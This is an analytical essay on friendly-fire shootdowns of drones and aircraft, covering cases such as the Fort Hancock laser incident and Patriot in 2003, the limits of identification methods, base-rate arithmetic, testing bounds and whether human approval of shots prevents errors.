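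Calcalist's "several" drones and Pruden's 40 per cent could both be right. Troops with rifles and jammers may have caused most of the losses, while the officers who spoke to Calcalist were discussing interceptor missiles. Israel may also have hit few drones in total.

Vladyslav Voloshyn, a Ukrainian military spokesman, said that Russian troops in the war in Ukraine shoot down one in six of their own drones, according to Censor.NET's *Fiber-optic cable breaks, manufacturing defects, and "friendly fire"*. He cited intercepted Russian communications, but as a spokesman for the other side he has a reason to choose unflattering ones. There seems to be no comparable public figure for Ukrainian drones shot down by their own side.

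Russian soldiers also have a reason to hide these mistakes. *Russian Forces Shoot Down Own Drones, Then Claim Them as Trophies*, a summary of a Moscow Times report by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, says that some soldiers present the wreckage as Ukrainian to collect a reward. It attributes the mistakes to poor communication between neighbouring units and the mobile teams that shoot at drones, which often do not know friendly flight paths. If the account is accurate, Russian records count some friendly losses as enemy drones destroyed.

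An army may lose more drones to its own jamming than to its own fire. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian drones, estimated that Russia's own jammers disabled about half of its drones before they reached Ukrainian positions, according to Ukranews' *Every second russian drone falls due to action of "friendly" EW systems*. He blamed poor coordination between drone operators and jamming crews. RUSI, a British defence institute, had also found that Russian jamming units tended not to coordinate with other units, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. Bendett's estimate may be out of date, since both armies now also fly drones controlled through fibre-optic cables, which radio jamming does not affect.

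A jammer can bring down a friendly drone that nobody has misidentified, because it drowns out the signals of every drone in range that uses its frequency, including drones its crew has never seen. An agreed timetable of frequencies would help prevent this, but better recognition software would not help much. The Pentagon exempts autonomous jamming of equipment from its senior review of autonomous weapons, which makes less sense if the review is meant to protect friendly drones as well as people.

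### The laser at Fort Hancock

The best-documented recent case happened outside any war. On 25 February 2026, the US military used a laser to destroy a small drone near Fort Hancock, a Texas community on the Mexican border about 50 miles from El Paso. The drone belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), as officials confirmed to Altman and Newdick (2026) for *Drone That LOCUST Laser Shot Down On Border Was Small*. According to Laser Wars' *The US Military's First Confirmed Laser Kill*, this was the first time officials had publicly confirmed that a US military laser had brought down a drone outside testing.

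The Army had lent CBP the same kind of laser, called LOCUST, earlier that year. CBP fired it near El Paso in early February at what it thought was a Mexican drug cartel's drone, but news reports later identified the object as a party balloon. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had not finished a safety review of the laser, closed the airspace over El Paso and reopened it after about eight hours. Two weeks later, CBP therefore had good reason to know that lasers were in use along the border.

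Nobody has publicly named the unit or operator responsible for the second shot. In a joint statement, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP said the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in "military airspace". The FAA had already restricted flights around Fort Hancock, so the crew had some reason to think an unannounced drone did not belong there. They also had reason to expect cartel drones. Officials told Congress they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the southern border in the second half of 2024 (Funk and Toropin, 2026, *Our heads are exploding*).

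CBP did not tell the laser unit that it was launching a drone, and the military did not coordinate with the FAA before using the laser, according to officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, in a report carried by Insurance Journal (2026). The FAA learned of the shot only afterwards. Notice from CBP would probably have saved the drone. Notice to the FAA mainly protects passing aircraft from the beam, and could have saved the drone only if the FAA had known about CBP's flight and told the laser unit.

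LOCUST automates aiming far more than it automates the decision to fire. It can take cues from radio sensors, and its infrared cameras automatically search for and track targets, according to the manufacturer's datasheet, AV's *LOCUST Directed Energy Counter-UAS System* (2025). A laser must stay on one weak spot for several seconds to destroy a drone, so software keeps the beam steady while the operator uses a video-game controller, according to Laser Wars' *The Xboxification of Laser Weapons*. Both sources describe the product in general, and its settings that day are not public. But no public account suggests that the laser chose its target or fired by itself.

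Most likely, a person ordered the shot without knowing whose drone it was, and the software then aimed at it accurately. The operator could presumably have switched off the beam during the seconds it needed to burn through the drone, but only if someone from CBP had been watching and able to reach the crew.

A preliminary internal Pentagon report supports this explanation. It found that CBP had given no notice, which led the military to treat the drone as unknown, a Pentagon official told The New York Times, according to Flying's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure*. This is one official's summary of the Pentagon's own account, which mainly blames another agency. It does not explain why the military did not ask CBP, an obvious possible owner of a drone on the border.

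Three Democratic members of Congress blamed poor coordination and a lack of training for people who operate counter-drone weapons. Training the crew to call CBP before firing would have helped, but more practice with the controller would not have revealed the drone's owner. Duckworth (2026), a Democratic senator from Illinois, asked the inspectors general of three departments on 13 March to investigate both February incidents. The inspectors general do not appear to have published any findings on the shooting. The Pentagon's inspector general is separately evaluating how well the department's counter-drone systems work together. It revised the evaluation in June, but DoD Office of Inspector General's *Reannouncement of the Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) does not mention the Texas case.

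The military kept using lasers on the border. In March it tested them with the FAA in New Mexico to address the agency's safety concerns, according to *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents* (Shepardson, 2026). In late August it shot down three cartel drones in the Rio Grande Valley with another Army laser, according to *US military uses laser to down three Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026). By early September the total had reached 11 in less than two weeks, military officials told CBS News (2026). Neither the tests, which dealt with danger to aircraft, nor the number of drones destroyed shows whether CBP and the laser crews now tell each other what they are flying.

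### A Reaper over Syria

On 9 December 2024 the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) shot down an American MQ-9 Reaper over northern Syria. The SDF, a Kurdish-led force, was America's main partner against Islamic State there. It was also fighting Turkish-backed rebels, and Turkish drones were operating against it. An American defence official said the SDF had "misidentified the unmanned aircraft as a threat", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *American MQ-9 Drone Shot Down in Syria*.

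The magazine does not report what weapon the SDF used or whether its crew tried to identify the drone, so the case provides little evidence about automation. The day after the shooting, the SDF released a video of what it called the destruction of a Turkish drone, but it is unclear whether the two events were connected.

The shootdown does show a limit of IFF. A Reaper is large enough to carry a transponder, but a transponder helps only if the people on the ground have an interrogator and the current codes. A militia may well have neither, and an army has good reason not to give its codes to a force that might lose them. The Americans could instead have told the SDF when and where the Reaper would fly, but they would have had to trust the SDF with details of their surveillance.

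### Drones destroyed on purpose

It can be hard to tell whether a force shot down its own drone deliberately or by mistake. On 4 May 2023 Ukrainian forces shot down one of their own Bayraktar TB2s, a large Turkish-made drone, over Kyiv. The Ukrainian air force said that its operators had lost control of the drone on a planned flight, probably because of a technical fault, and that it had destroyed the aircraft to avoid "unwanted consequences". Nobody was hurt.

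The War Zone's *Ukrainian TB2 Shot Down Over Kyiv By Friendly Forces* found this explanation plausible, because armed forces commonly destroy drones they can no longer control. But the city's defenders could have mistaken the TB2 for a Russian drone. Russia had attacked Kyiv with drones the night before, the defenders were on alert, and a TB2 flies somewhat like certain Russian drones. A force that had made an embarrassing mistake might also prefer to describe it as deliberate. The official account is still better supported, so a careful count would list the TB2 as a deliberate loss, with some doubt.

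Such a decision does not always concern a country's own aircraft. In December 2025 Turkey's defence ministry described how its forces had shot down a stray drone (Yaylali, 2025, *Turkish defense ministry describes tricky shoot-down of wayward drone*). The problem in these cases is predicting where the wreckage will land and whether the drone might regain control, not identifying the drone.

### The unexamined track at Tower 22

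A force that worries too much about shooting down its own drones may let an enemy drone through. This initially appeared to have happened on 28 January 2024 at Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, where an attack drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 70 people. The next day, two anonymous officials said that troops might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning to base and therefore had not tried to shoot it down (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). But officials later told The Washington Post that the drone had probably flown too low to be detected.

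Army investigators reached a different conclusion, blaming the watch team's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The Washington Post (2025) obtained their report, though the Army withheld more than half of its 4,500 pages. At 5.30 a.m. the team was following an American drone as it came in to land. A minute later, the radar picked up an unknown object approaching from the south. The team kept watching the friendly drone, the base's surveillance camera stayed pointed at it, and the attack drone struck four minutes after the radar contact.

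So the friendly drone seems to have distracted the crew, who never decided that the other one was friendly. Some told investigators they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter. The militants may have timed the attack to coincide with the landing. The crew were exhausted from 12-hour night shifts and unsure who could make decisions, and their radars did not classify objects as drones.

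Software could have helped by sounding an alarm about any unexplained track heading for the base. An autonomous weapon would have been riskier, because two drones, one of them American, were approaching the outpost within minutes of each other. Commanders had refused the base's request for an air-defence system four months earlier, and it had only electronic systems for disrupting drones, with no weapon that could shoot one down. But the crew could have ordered everyone to take cover without knowing whose drone it was. Four minutes was enough time for that, and a false alarm would have meant only some lost sleep.

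### Why small drones are hard to identify

Ordinary IFF equipment is too heavy for many small drones and uses power that they need to stay in the air. The power a quadcopter needs to hover is proportional to its weight^1.5. A 200-gram transponder would increase a one-kilogram quadcopter's weight by 20 per cent and the power it needs by about 31 per cent. This would cut a 30-minute flight to about 23 minutes, before counting the electricity the transponder uses. By the same rule, the transponder would shorten a seven-kilogram Skylark's three-hour flight by only about seven minutes. Miniature IFF is therefore much more practical for a Skylark than for the quadcopters that make up half the traffic near the front.

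Small units also launch drones without telling anyone. Pruden asked how the Marines could put "thousands of these things" in the air without informing their own air defences. An army can require a flight plan for every Reaper, but a squad may need its quadcopter in the air within a minute to look over the next hill. Both sides may fly the same commercial model, so soldiers may not be able to tell whose drone it is, even up close.

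Pruden wanted a tablet that would show a Marine when an approaching drone "is ours". In 2024 he said the Marines were still at a very early stage of this work. The main ways to identify friendly drones are image recognition, radio signatures, miniature IFF (identification friend or foe) systems and shared flight data.

**Image recognition** uses a camera and a trained program to label an aircraft by its appearance. This can be enough to tell friend from enemy when only one side flies a particular model. MaXon's interceptor software, for example, looks for Shahed-type drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Autonomous Technology to Hunt Down Shahed Drones* (2026). A Shahed's shape is good evidence that it is Russian. The method is much less useful for commercial quadcopters, because their shape gives almost no evidence of who owns them.

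US Navy researchers trained such programs for laser weapons on synthetic images, real images and a mixture of the two, and the real images gave the fewest errors, according to New Atlas' *US Navy uses AI to train laser weapons against drones*. The software is meant to classify the target, work out which way it is facing and keep the beam on a chosen spot, according to the US Navy. Better results on those tasks would make a laser more effective but would not establish whose drone it was hitting.

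Troops can paint a marking on their own drones, but an armed drone has to get close enough to see it. In the interceptor camera described earlier, a 30-centimetre marking covers about one pixel at 300 metres and 11 pixels at 30 metres. At 30 metres, an interceptor closing at 50 metres a second is 0.6 seconds from impact. A patrolling drone could use a zoom lens to see the marking from further away, or circle the target at close range before attacking. Commanders would have to change the markings often because an enemy can copy them.

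**Radio signatures** come from the signals that pass between a drone and its pilot. A receiver can recognise a drone's model by its frequencies and the pattern in which it switches between them. As with images, this doesn't distinguish friendly drones from enemy ones if both sides use the same model. A friendly drone can identify itself more reliably by adding a coded identifier to the signals it already sends. This adds almost no weight, and changing the code regularly makes it hard for an enemy to copy.

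The method fails when a drone sends no radio signals, as when it is controlled through a fibre-optic cable. Trevithick points out that more autonomous drones will send fewer control signals, which will make friendly ones harder to recognise. Forces have strong reasons to use both kinds of drone, because an enemy can jam radio signals or use them to find the pilot. But using them may make it more likely that forces shoot down their own drones.

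**Miniature IFF** has the advantage of keeping the drone silent until it receives a valid coded question. But the armed drone, or a radar that sends it information, must carry the interrogator. Front-line drones also often crash in enemy territory, and each may carry a working transponder. The codes therefore have to expire quickly or erase themselves, and if a unit misses an update, its drones will fail to answer.

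**Shared flight data** needs no extra equipment on the drone. Pilots enter a time, area and height on a network before launch, or their control stations report each drone's position as it flies. The armed drone's software then compares an unknown track with this data. In Texas, one entry visible to the laser crew would probably have prevented the shootdown of the CBP drone.

At the front, matching a track with a listed drone is harder. If a friendly drone flies at 15 metres a second and its position updates every ten seconds, it may be up to 150 metres from its last reported position. If the shooter's radar is also off by 300 metres, the software must allow for a gap of up to 450 metres between the radar track and the reported position. An enemy drone within that distance could be mistaken for the friendly one. The safest rule is for the armed drone to hold its fire whenever a listed drone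 might be that close to the target. This protects the neighbouring brigade's drones but lets an enemy drone hide near them.

The list also has to reach the armed drone. Jamming can stop updates, and a commander may not want to circulate launch points that would help enemy artillery find the pilots. Areas and times sent before take-off are less precise than live positions, but the drone can still use them after the link fails. When a squad launches without warning, somebody has to spend a few seconds on even a rough entry while the squad waits to see what is over the hill.

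## How rare identification errors add up to shootings

Transponders, markings and flight lists reduce the chance that a weapon fires on a friendly aircraft, but they never eliminate it. When friendly aircraft greatly outnumber enemy ones, even a tiny chance of error for each aircraft adds up. Friendly aircraft can then make up a large share of those the weapon attacks, even if it fires on very few of the friendly aircraft it encounters.

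Let *R* be the number of friendly aircraft for each enemy target, *a* the chance that the weapon fires on any one friendly aircraft, and *d* the chance that it fires on any one enemy target. For each enemy target present, the weapon fires on average at *Ra* friendly aircraft and *d* enemy targets. The friendly share of everything it fires on is therefore

*Ra* / (*Ra* + *d*).

The same arithmetic applies to any automatic search for something rare. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms are the limiting factor in the performance of software that looks for intruders on computer networks.

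### Two jets in 41,000 sorties

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly jets. *R* is 41,000 divided by 9, or about 4,556, and *a* is 2 in 41,000, or 1 in 20,500. The crews engaged every threatening missile, so *d* is 1. *Ra* is about 0.22, and the friendly share is 2 in 11, or 18 per cent, a rate Hawley calls unacceptable.

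Overall accuracy would have hidden the problem. If every sortie that Patriot did not fire on counts as a correct decision, the system was right 99.995 per cent of the time. A Patriot force that never fired would have scored 99.98 per cent and stopped no missiles. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, similarly rejects accuracy as a measure of intrusion detectors because the huge number of harmless cases outweighs the few that matter.

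The figure of 1 in 20,500 is a rate per sortie, not per encounter. Many sorties never came within reach of a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board noted that with some 60 batteries deployed, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even very unlikely failures could lead to shootings. If only one sortie in ten came within reach, the chance of a shooting per exposed sortie was about 1 in 2,050. If every sortie passed all 60 batteries, the chance per encounter was about 1 in 1.2 million. The friendly share is 18 per cent in both cases because *R* changes in the opposite direction to *a*.

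Two shootings are also too few to estimate a rate precisely. If they were independent, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 5,700 sorties to 1 in 170,000. The formula leaves out false tracks, which are targets that exist only on a screen. If Hawley is right that the missile that hit the F/A-18 was launched at one, the software had not misidentified the jet.

Even so, at least one mistake can be likely in a large war even when *a* is small. The chance of at least one in *n* sorties is 1 − (1 − *a*)^*n*, which is 86 per cent for 41,000 sorties at 1 in 20,500. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, Pollanen (2025) makes a similar calculation for software that flags suspects. A program that wrongly flags one innocent person in about 4,400 will flag some 226 in a city of a million. For Patriot's friendly share to fall to 1 per cent, *a* would have had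 to be about 1 in 451,000, or 22 times lower.

### Ten friendly drones for every enemy one

Pruden's figure that 40 per cent of the drones Israel knocked out were its own has no stated period or place, so it can only illustrate the formula. Suppose there were ten friendly drones in the air for every enemy one, and shots at either kind were equally likely to hit. A friendly share of 40 per cent means that *Ra* is two-thirds of *d*. Since *R* is ten, *a* is one fifteenth of *d*, so troops would have fired on each friendly drone about one fifteenth as often as on each enemy one. If they fired on 60 per cent of enemy drones, they would have fired on only 4 per cent of friendly ones.

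If the two sides had equal numbers of drones in the air, the same 40 per cent would mean that troops fired on friendly drones two-thirds as often as on enemy ones, which is not much better than ignoring identity. Pruden's figure alone therefore doesn't show how careful the troops were, because it also depends on how many of the drones overhead were friendly.

*R* matters as much as *a*. Suppose the armed drone patrolling near the front attacks every enemy drone it meets and one friendly drone in 15. If it meets ten friendly drones for every enemy drone, 40 per cent of its targets are friendly. If it meets equal numbers of each, 6 per cent are. A commander who keeps half the friendly drones out of the patrol area lowers the friendly share as much as an engineer who halves the error rate, and can probably do it sooner.

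*R* also changes during a war. When a force destroys most of the enemy's drones, its friendly share rises even if it identifies drones as accurately as before. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1993 study, describes the extreme case, in which overwhelming firepower leaves only Americans shooting, so only friendly fire can kill Americans.

A laboratory test can mislead for the same reason. Erbacher notes that researchers usually test intrusion detectors on data containing far too many attacks, 40 per cent in one case. If engineers tested the patrolling drone's software on a group of aircraft in which 40 per cent were enemy, about 9 per cent of its targets would be friendly. At the front, with ten friendly drones to each enemy one, 40 per cent of the same software's targets would be friendly.

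### The cost of a stricter rule

A weapon that needs more evidence before it fires will hit fewer friendly aircraft but let more enemies through. Ralston (1999), in *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, begins by noting that a force could avoid shooting down any friend by never declaring an aircraft hostile, or attack every enemy by declaring every aircraft hostile. Every practical rule falls between these extremes, accepting some risk to friendly aircraft in order to attack more enemies.

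Ralston's example is an air-defence system with four sources of evidence: an IFF query, a visual observer, a sensor that recognises aircraft types, and reports from a command network. The performance figures are invented. The table applies them to rules that require more and more of the sources to indicate an enemy, on the assumption that the sources' errors are independent.

| The weapon fires if | Enemies it fires on | Friends it fires on | Friendly share, equal numbers | Friendly share, ten friends per enemy |
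|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no IFF reply | 90% | 40% | 31% | 82% |
| The observer also reports an enemy | 45% | 4% | 8% | 47% |
| The type also looks hostile | 13.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 13% |
| The network also reports an enemy | 2.7% | 0.01% | 0.4% | 4% |

Under the strictest rule, the weapon fires on one in 10,000 friendly aircraft and lets more than 97 per cent of enemies through. It would have few targets, but at the 2003 ratio of 4,556 friendly aircraft per enemy, about 94 per cent of them would still be friendly.

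Ralston has a better method than adding requirements. For each combination of readings, an analyst works out how many times more likely an enemy is to produce it than a friend, and the weapon fires only when that ratio is high enough. Firing does less expected harm than holding fire when the ratio is above *RF*/*E*, where *F* is the harm of destroying a friendly aircraft and *E* is the harm of leaving an enemy alone.

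In Ralston's example, a missing IFF reply is 2.25 times as likely from an enemy drone as from a friendly one. A hostile report from the observer multiplies this ratio by five, to 11.25. If there are ten friendly drones per enemy and losing a friendly drone does as much harm as sparing an enemy one, the ratio must exceed ten to justify firing. A missing reply alone would not meet this threshold, but both signs together would, narrowly. If losing a friendly drone does only a tenth as much harm as sparing an enemy one, the ratio only has to exceed one. The weapon should then fire on a missing reply alone, although 82 per cent of the drones it attacked would be friendly. Few commanders would accept this, which may mean that they value their own drones more highly than they say.

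The same trade-off applies to casualties. *Avoiding Fratricide* sketches total losses as a curve that falls as a force tightens its rules against friendly fire, then rises again as more enemies survive to attack. Strict identification rules allegedly added to losses in the 1991 Gulf War by letting an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet, but the Pentagon thought, without being certain, that a ground-launched missile had hit the jet. The level of strictness that minimizes losses depends on the circumstances, so the Defense Science Board's *Report of the DSB Task Force on Combat Identification* says field commanders should set their rules of engagement to suit the situation.

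### Checks that fail together

A second check is most useful when it catches the mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose each of two checks mistakes one friendly drone in 100 for an enemy. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one friendly drone in 10,000. But if half of each check's errors have a shared cause, such as a flight plan that never arrived, both will be wrong about one in 200. The second check then halves the error rate instead of reducing it a hundredfold.

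The Tornado's loss was close to the worst case because the missing IFF reply counted against the jet twice, once in the software's label and again in the crew's own query. According to Gadsden and Outteridge's (2006) historical analysis of friendly fire, a valid Mode 4 reply would have stopped the software from classifying the jet as a threat.

Ralston warns of a similar overlap in command networks. A report on the network may be based on somebody else's earlier IFF query, so a crew that compares the report with its own query may be counting the same evidence twice.

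Long lists of suspicious signs have this weakness too. Pollanen shows that when indicators are correlated, the average number of chance matches stays the same but large clusters of matches become more common. A quadcopter that a friendly squad launched in a hurry may fly low, carry no transponder, match no flight plan and come from an unexpected direction. A program might count these as four separate signs of an enemy, though all four result from the squad's haste.

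Overlap also makes it hard to combine estimates of how much friendly fire different remedies would prevent. *Avoiding Fratricide* imagines one group of engineers who say that better IFF would prevent 75 per cent of friendly fire, and another who say the same about better knowledge of where friendly units are. Both can be right, but the two remedies together cannot prevent 150 per cent. About 6 per cent of the shootings remain if the remedies work independently, but 25 per cent remain if both prevent the same shootings, in which case the money for one of them was wasted.

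### What testing can prove

Suppose testers fly friendly aircraft past a weapon *n* times and it never fires on one. If the true error rate is *x*, the chance of that result is (1 − *x*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *x* is about 3/*n*, so testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*. To rule out a rate of 1 in 20,500, they need about 61,500 trials without a mistake, which would take about 20 months at 100 trials a day. A single mistake would raise the number of trials needed to about 97,000.

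Success would show only that the weapon probably makes fewer mistakes per trial than Patriot made per sortie in 2003, when it shot down two jets in a month. Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that developers would need somewhere between hundreds of millions and hundreds of billions of miles of test driving to show how reliably such cars avoid deaths and injuries.

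Small drones are an easier case if their owners can tolerate some losses. Suppose there are ten friendly drones for every enemy one, and the weapon attacks every enemy. To keep friendly drones below 1 per cent of those attacked, the weapon must mistake fewer than about 1 in 990 friendly drones for enemies. Testers could demonstrate this with about 3,000 error-free trials, which a well-funded programme could manage. These trials would not measure the risk to helicopters, which would need their own trials and a much lower error limit.

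The bound also holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the conditions the weapon will meet in use. Flying the same quadcopter past the same camera 3,000 times on clear days is closer to one independent trial than to 3,000. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about self-driving cars. Hand-picked difficult scenarios can reveal faults, but testers can't estimate the remaining risk unless they also know how often each scenario occurs in real traffic. If the trials are simulated, testers also can't be sure how closely they match reality. A software update can change the failure rate, and in a drone war updates may arrive every few weeks, well before the trials are finished.

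Armies have failed to meet much lower standards than this. Patriot's developers assumed that operators would make up for the software's known classification errors, but according to Hawley, nobody tested that assumption before 2003. In the 2006 trial, Hawley's team also saw planners rewrite many of the test events to suit the poorly prepared crews. An error-free result under those conditions would reflect the rewritten events rather than the crews' ability.

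### Why a list of incidents gives no error rate

An error rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of chances to make one. A list of friendly-fire incidents includes only some of the mistakes, and nobody publishes how often a Phalanx gun, an Iron Dome battery or a laser crew tracked a friendly aircraft and held fire. The incidents can show that a kind of failure happens and help explain how, but they can't be used to calculate a rate, because ten incidents could come from a thousand encounters or ten million.

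The count of mistakes is also incomplete, and it grows when investigators get better tools. In the 1991 Gulf War, only American tanks fired depleted-uranium shells, which leave a distinctive trace on whatever they hit, so a quick test could show which vehicles American tanks had struck. *Avoiding Fratricide* suggests this is partly why friendly fire seemed so much worse than in earlier wars, when neither the shooter nor the victim might ever have known about it. A quadcopter that falls in no man's land leaves even less to examine, and its pilot may blame jamming for the loss.

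The rate of friendly fire can change a hundredfold depending on what the deaths are compared with. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 per cent. The same 35 deaths equal about 0.2 per cent of the 20,000 or more enemy soldiers killed. Neither figure measures the chance that an American gunner would mistake a friend for an enemy.

In medicine, doctors and patients report suspected side effects when they happen to notice them. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using such reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Reports of friendly fire are incomplete in the same way, and the people who write them may face punishment.

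Better records would help only if they separated attacks on friendly aircraft from failures to fire on enemy aircraft. A log might show that a weapon made four errors in 50,000 decisions, but not which kind they were. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that records this coarse can lead to dangerously optimistic claims about reliability, even when analysts try to use them cautiously.

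Somebody would also have to establish whether each drone the weapon assessed was friendly or hostile. Wreckage may identify a drone that the weapon destroyed, but one that it left alone may fly away without anyone learning whose it was. Friendly units' flight logs could settle many of those cases, if squads flying quadcopters kept them.

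## Whether human approval prevents friendly fire

An operator who approves each shot protects friendly drones only by refusing the shots aimed at them. Let *c* be the share of wrongly proposed friendly targets that the operator refuses, and *r* the share of enemy targets that the operator refuses by mistake. With *R*, *a* and *d* as before, the friendly share of the drones attacked becomes

*Ra*(1 − *c*) / (*Ra*(1 − *c*) + *d*(1 − *r*)).

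In the earlier example, there are ten friendly drones for every enemy one and the software wrongly proposes one friendly drone in 15 as a target, so 40 per cent of the proposed targets are friendly. An operator who sees only the software's label can't tell which proposals are wrong. If that operator refuses one proposal in ten at random, the drone fires less often, but 40 per cent of its targets are still friendly. An operator who can check the label might refuse nine in ten of the friendly targets and one in ten of the enemy ones, which would cut the friendly share to 7 per cent.

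### What a real check requires

An operator needs independent information, time and training to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones, much as Bode and Watts argue. The operator also needs the authority to refuse an attack.

Information is independent if it can be right when the software is wrong. A flight list meets this condition, but a second screen showing the same label does not. The operator also needs enough time to ask a question and get an answer. Authority to refuse is the easiest condition to overlook. An operator may formally have it and still approve doubtful shots if superiors investigate every enemy drone that gets away but nobody investigates the loss of a friendly quadcopter. A recent Pentagon order requires any delay or denial of a counter-drone request to be recorded as a "risk of inaction". The order applies to officials and equipment, but a similar rule for operators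 would push them towards firing.

An army can test whether its operators meet these conditions by giving friendly drones a false "enemy" label in exercises and counting how often operators refuse to fire. If they refuse all of 29 such shots, the army can be 95 per cent confident that operators catch at least nine in ten false labels, provided the trials are independent and realistic. That is far fewer trials than the 61,500 needed to show that a weapon makes fewer mistakes than Patriot did. But the false labels have to be rare, or operators will become more suspicious than they would be on an ordinary patrol. If one in every 50 proposed shots has a false label, the test takes 1,450 proposed shots.

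*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, so officials should examine its design before they sign a contract. This is true of what the screen can show and whether the weapon can receive an abort command, but less true of training, staffing and orders, which two American military services have handled very differently with similar machines.

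### The same automation in two services

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. The two systems offer nearly the same range of settings, from identifying each track by hand to firing automatically unless someone stops the weapon.

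The Army and Navy divided the work between people and machines differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode, and the Army's rote drills encouraged crews to trust it. In the Navy, several qualified officers and sailors work together to identify a track, and they can do so manually even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Navy training documents make these people responsible and warn them that the equipment can fail.

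A 1991 Navy manual warned crews that their IFF equipment might be faulty, and told them to get as many air units as possible to look at any aircraft that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, the manual said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew in a hurry would therefore treat an aircraft as an enemy even if the missing reply was due to a broken interrogator.

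Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army favoured the machine's decisions while the Navy favoured human ones, and that neither approach is fail-safe. Patriot crews accepted the system's wrong labels in 2003. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, the Aegis ship that shot down an Iranian airliner, misreported what their system showed. The study recommends qualification standards for users and regular reviews of the policies they work under.

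The comparison shows that an army can change how much its operators rely on a machine without changing the machine. It can't show which service's approach is safer, because it covers only a few accidents and one system worked on land and the other at sea. The study appeared in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg fired at two returning Navy jets. Investigators blamed that shooting partly on too much trust in the ship's technology, so crews can come to rely on a faulty display even in a service that officially prefers human judgment.

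Better crews also can't correct every fault. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the Vincennes and Patriot shootings to the way the armed forces bought and developed software. One example is an earlier Patriot failure, in which the computer tracked missiles less and less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a patch, but they did not hurry to install it because they doubted crews would run the system that long without restarting it. An operator asked to approve a shot could hardly have found that error on the screen.

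### Cadets and wrong advice

An experiment can measure how often people accept bad advice, which accident reports can't show. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, judged whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Their clues were the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from an earlier survey in nine countries.

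After five practice rounds, each participant judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the suggestion right or wrong at random.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, the picture contained enough detail for participants to find the right answer themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 such trials (3.9 per cent), and the comparison group from the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). These totals include trials in which the advice was correct. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

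Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that people are more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad. The cadet figure is probably misleading, because the total seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Cadets received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds. Across five easy rounds for each of 236 cadets, that makes about 519 rounds with advice, almost exactly the 516 trials in the results.

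The finding about wrong advice is encouraging, but the participants had better conditions than most weapon operators get. They chose an answer before they saw the suggestion, whereas a Patriot crew saw the software's symbol first. The participants also had a picture that could show the suggestion was wrong, while a picture of a quadcopter that both sides fly doesn't show who owns it. Designers could copy the experiment's order by showing the operator of the patrolling drone the image and the flight list, asking for a judgment, and then revealing the software's label.

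Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Both kinds of adviser were right or wrong at random, so the description gave cadets no good reason to trust one more than the other. An operator who hears that a weapon passed its trials may likewise trust it at a front line where conditions are very different from those on the test range.

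It is unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the comparison group, but the researchers found no significant link between that knowledge and resisting wrong advice. General military training may have helped, or people who attend West Point may differ in other ways. None of the participants was operating a weapon or expecting an attack.

Civilian research also suggests that the setting matters. *Explainable AI* studies test whether people make better decisions when a program gives reasons for its advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job, and stronger among paid online workers with no stake in the result. Patriot crews were doing their own job with their lives at stake and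 still accepted wrong labels, so motivation alone does not prevent such errors when people have little time and no other information to check.

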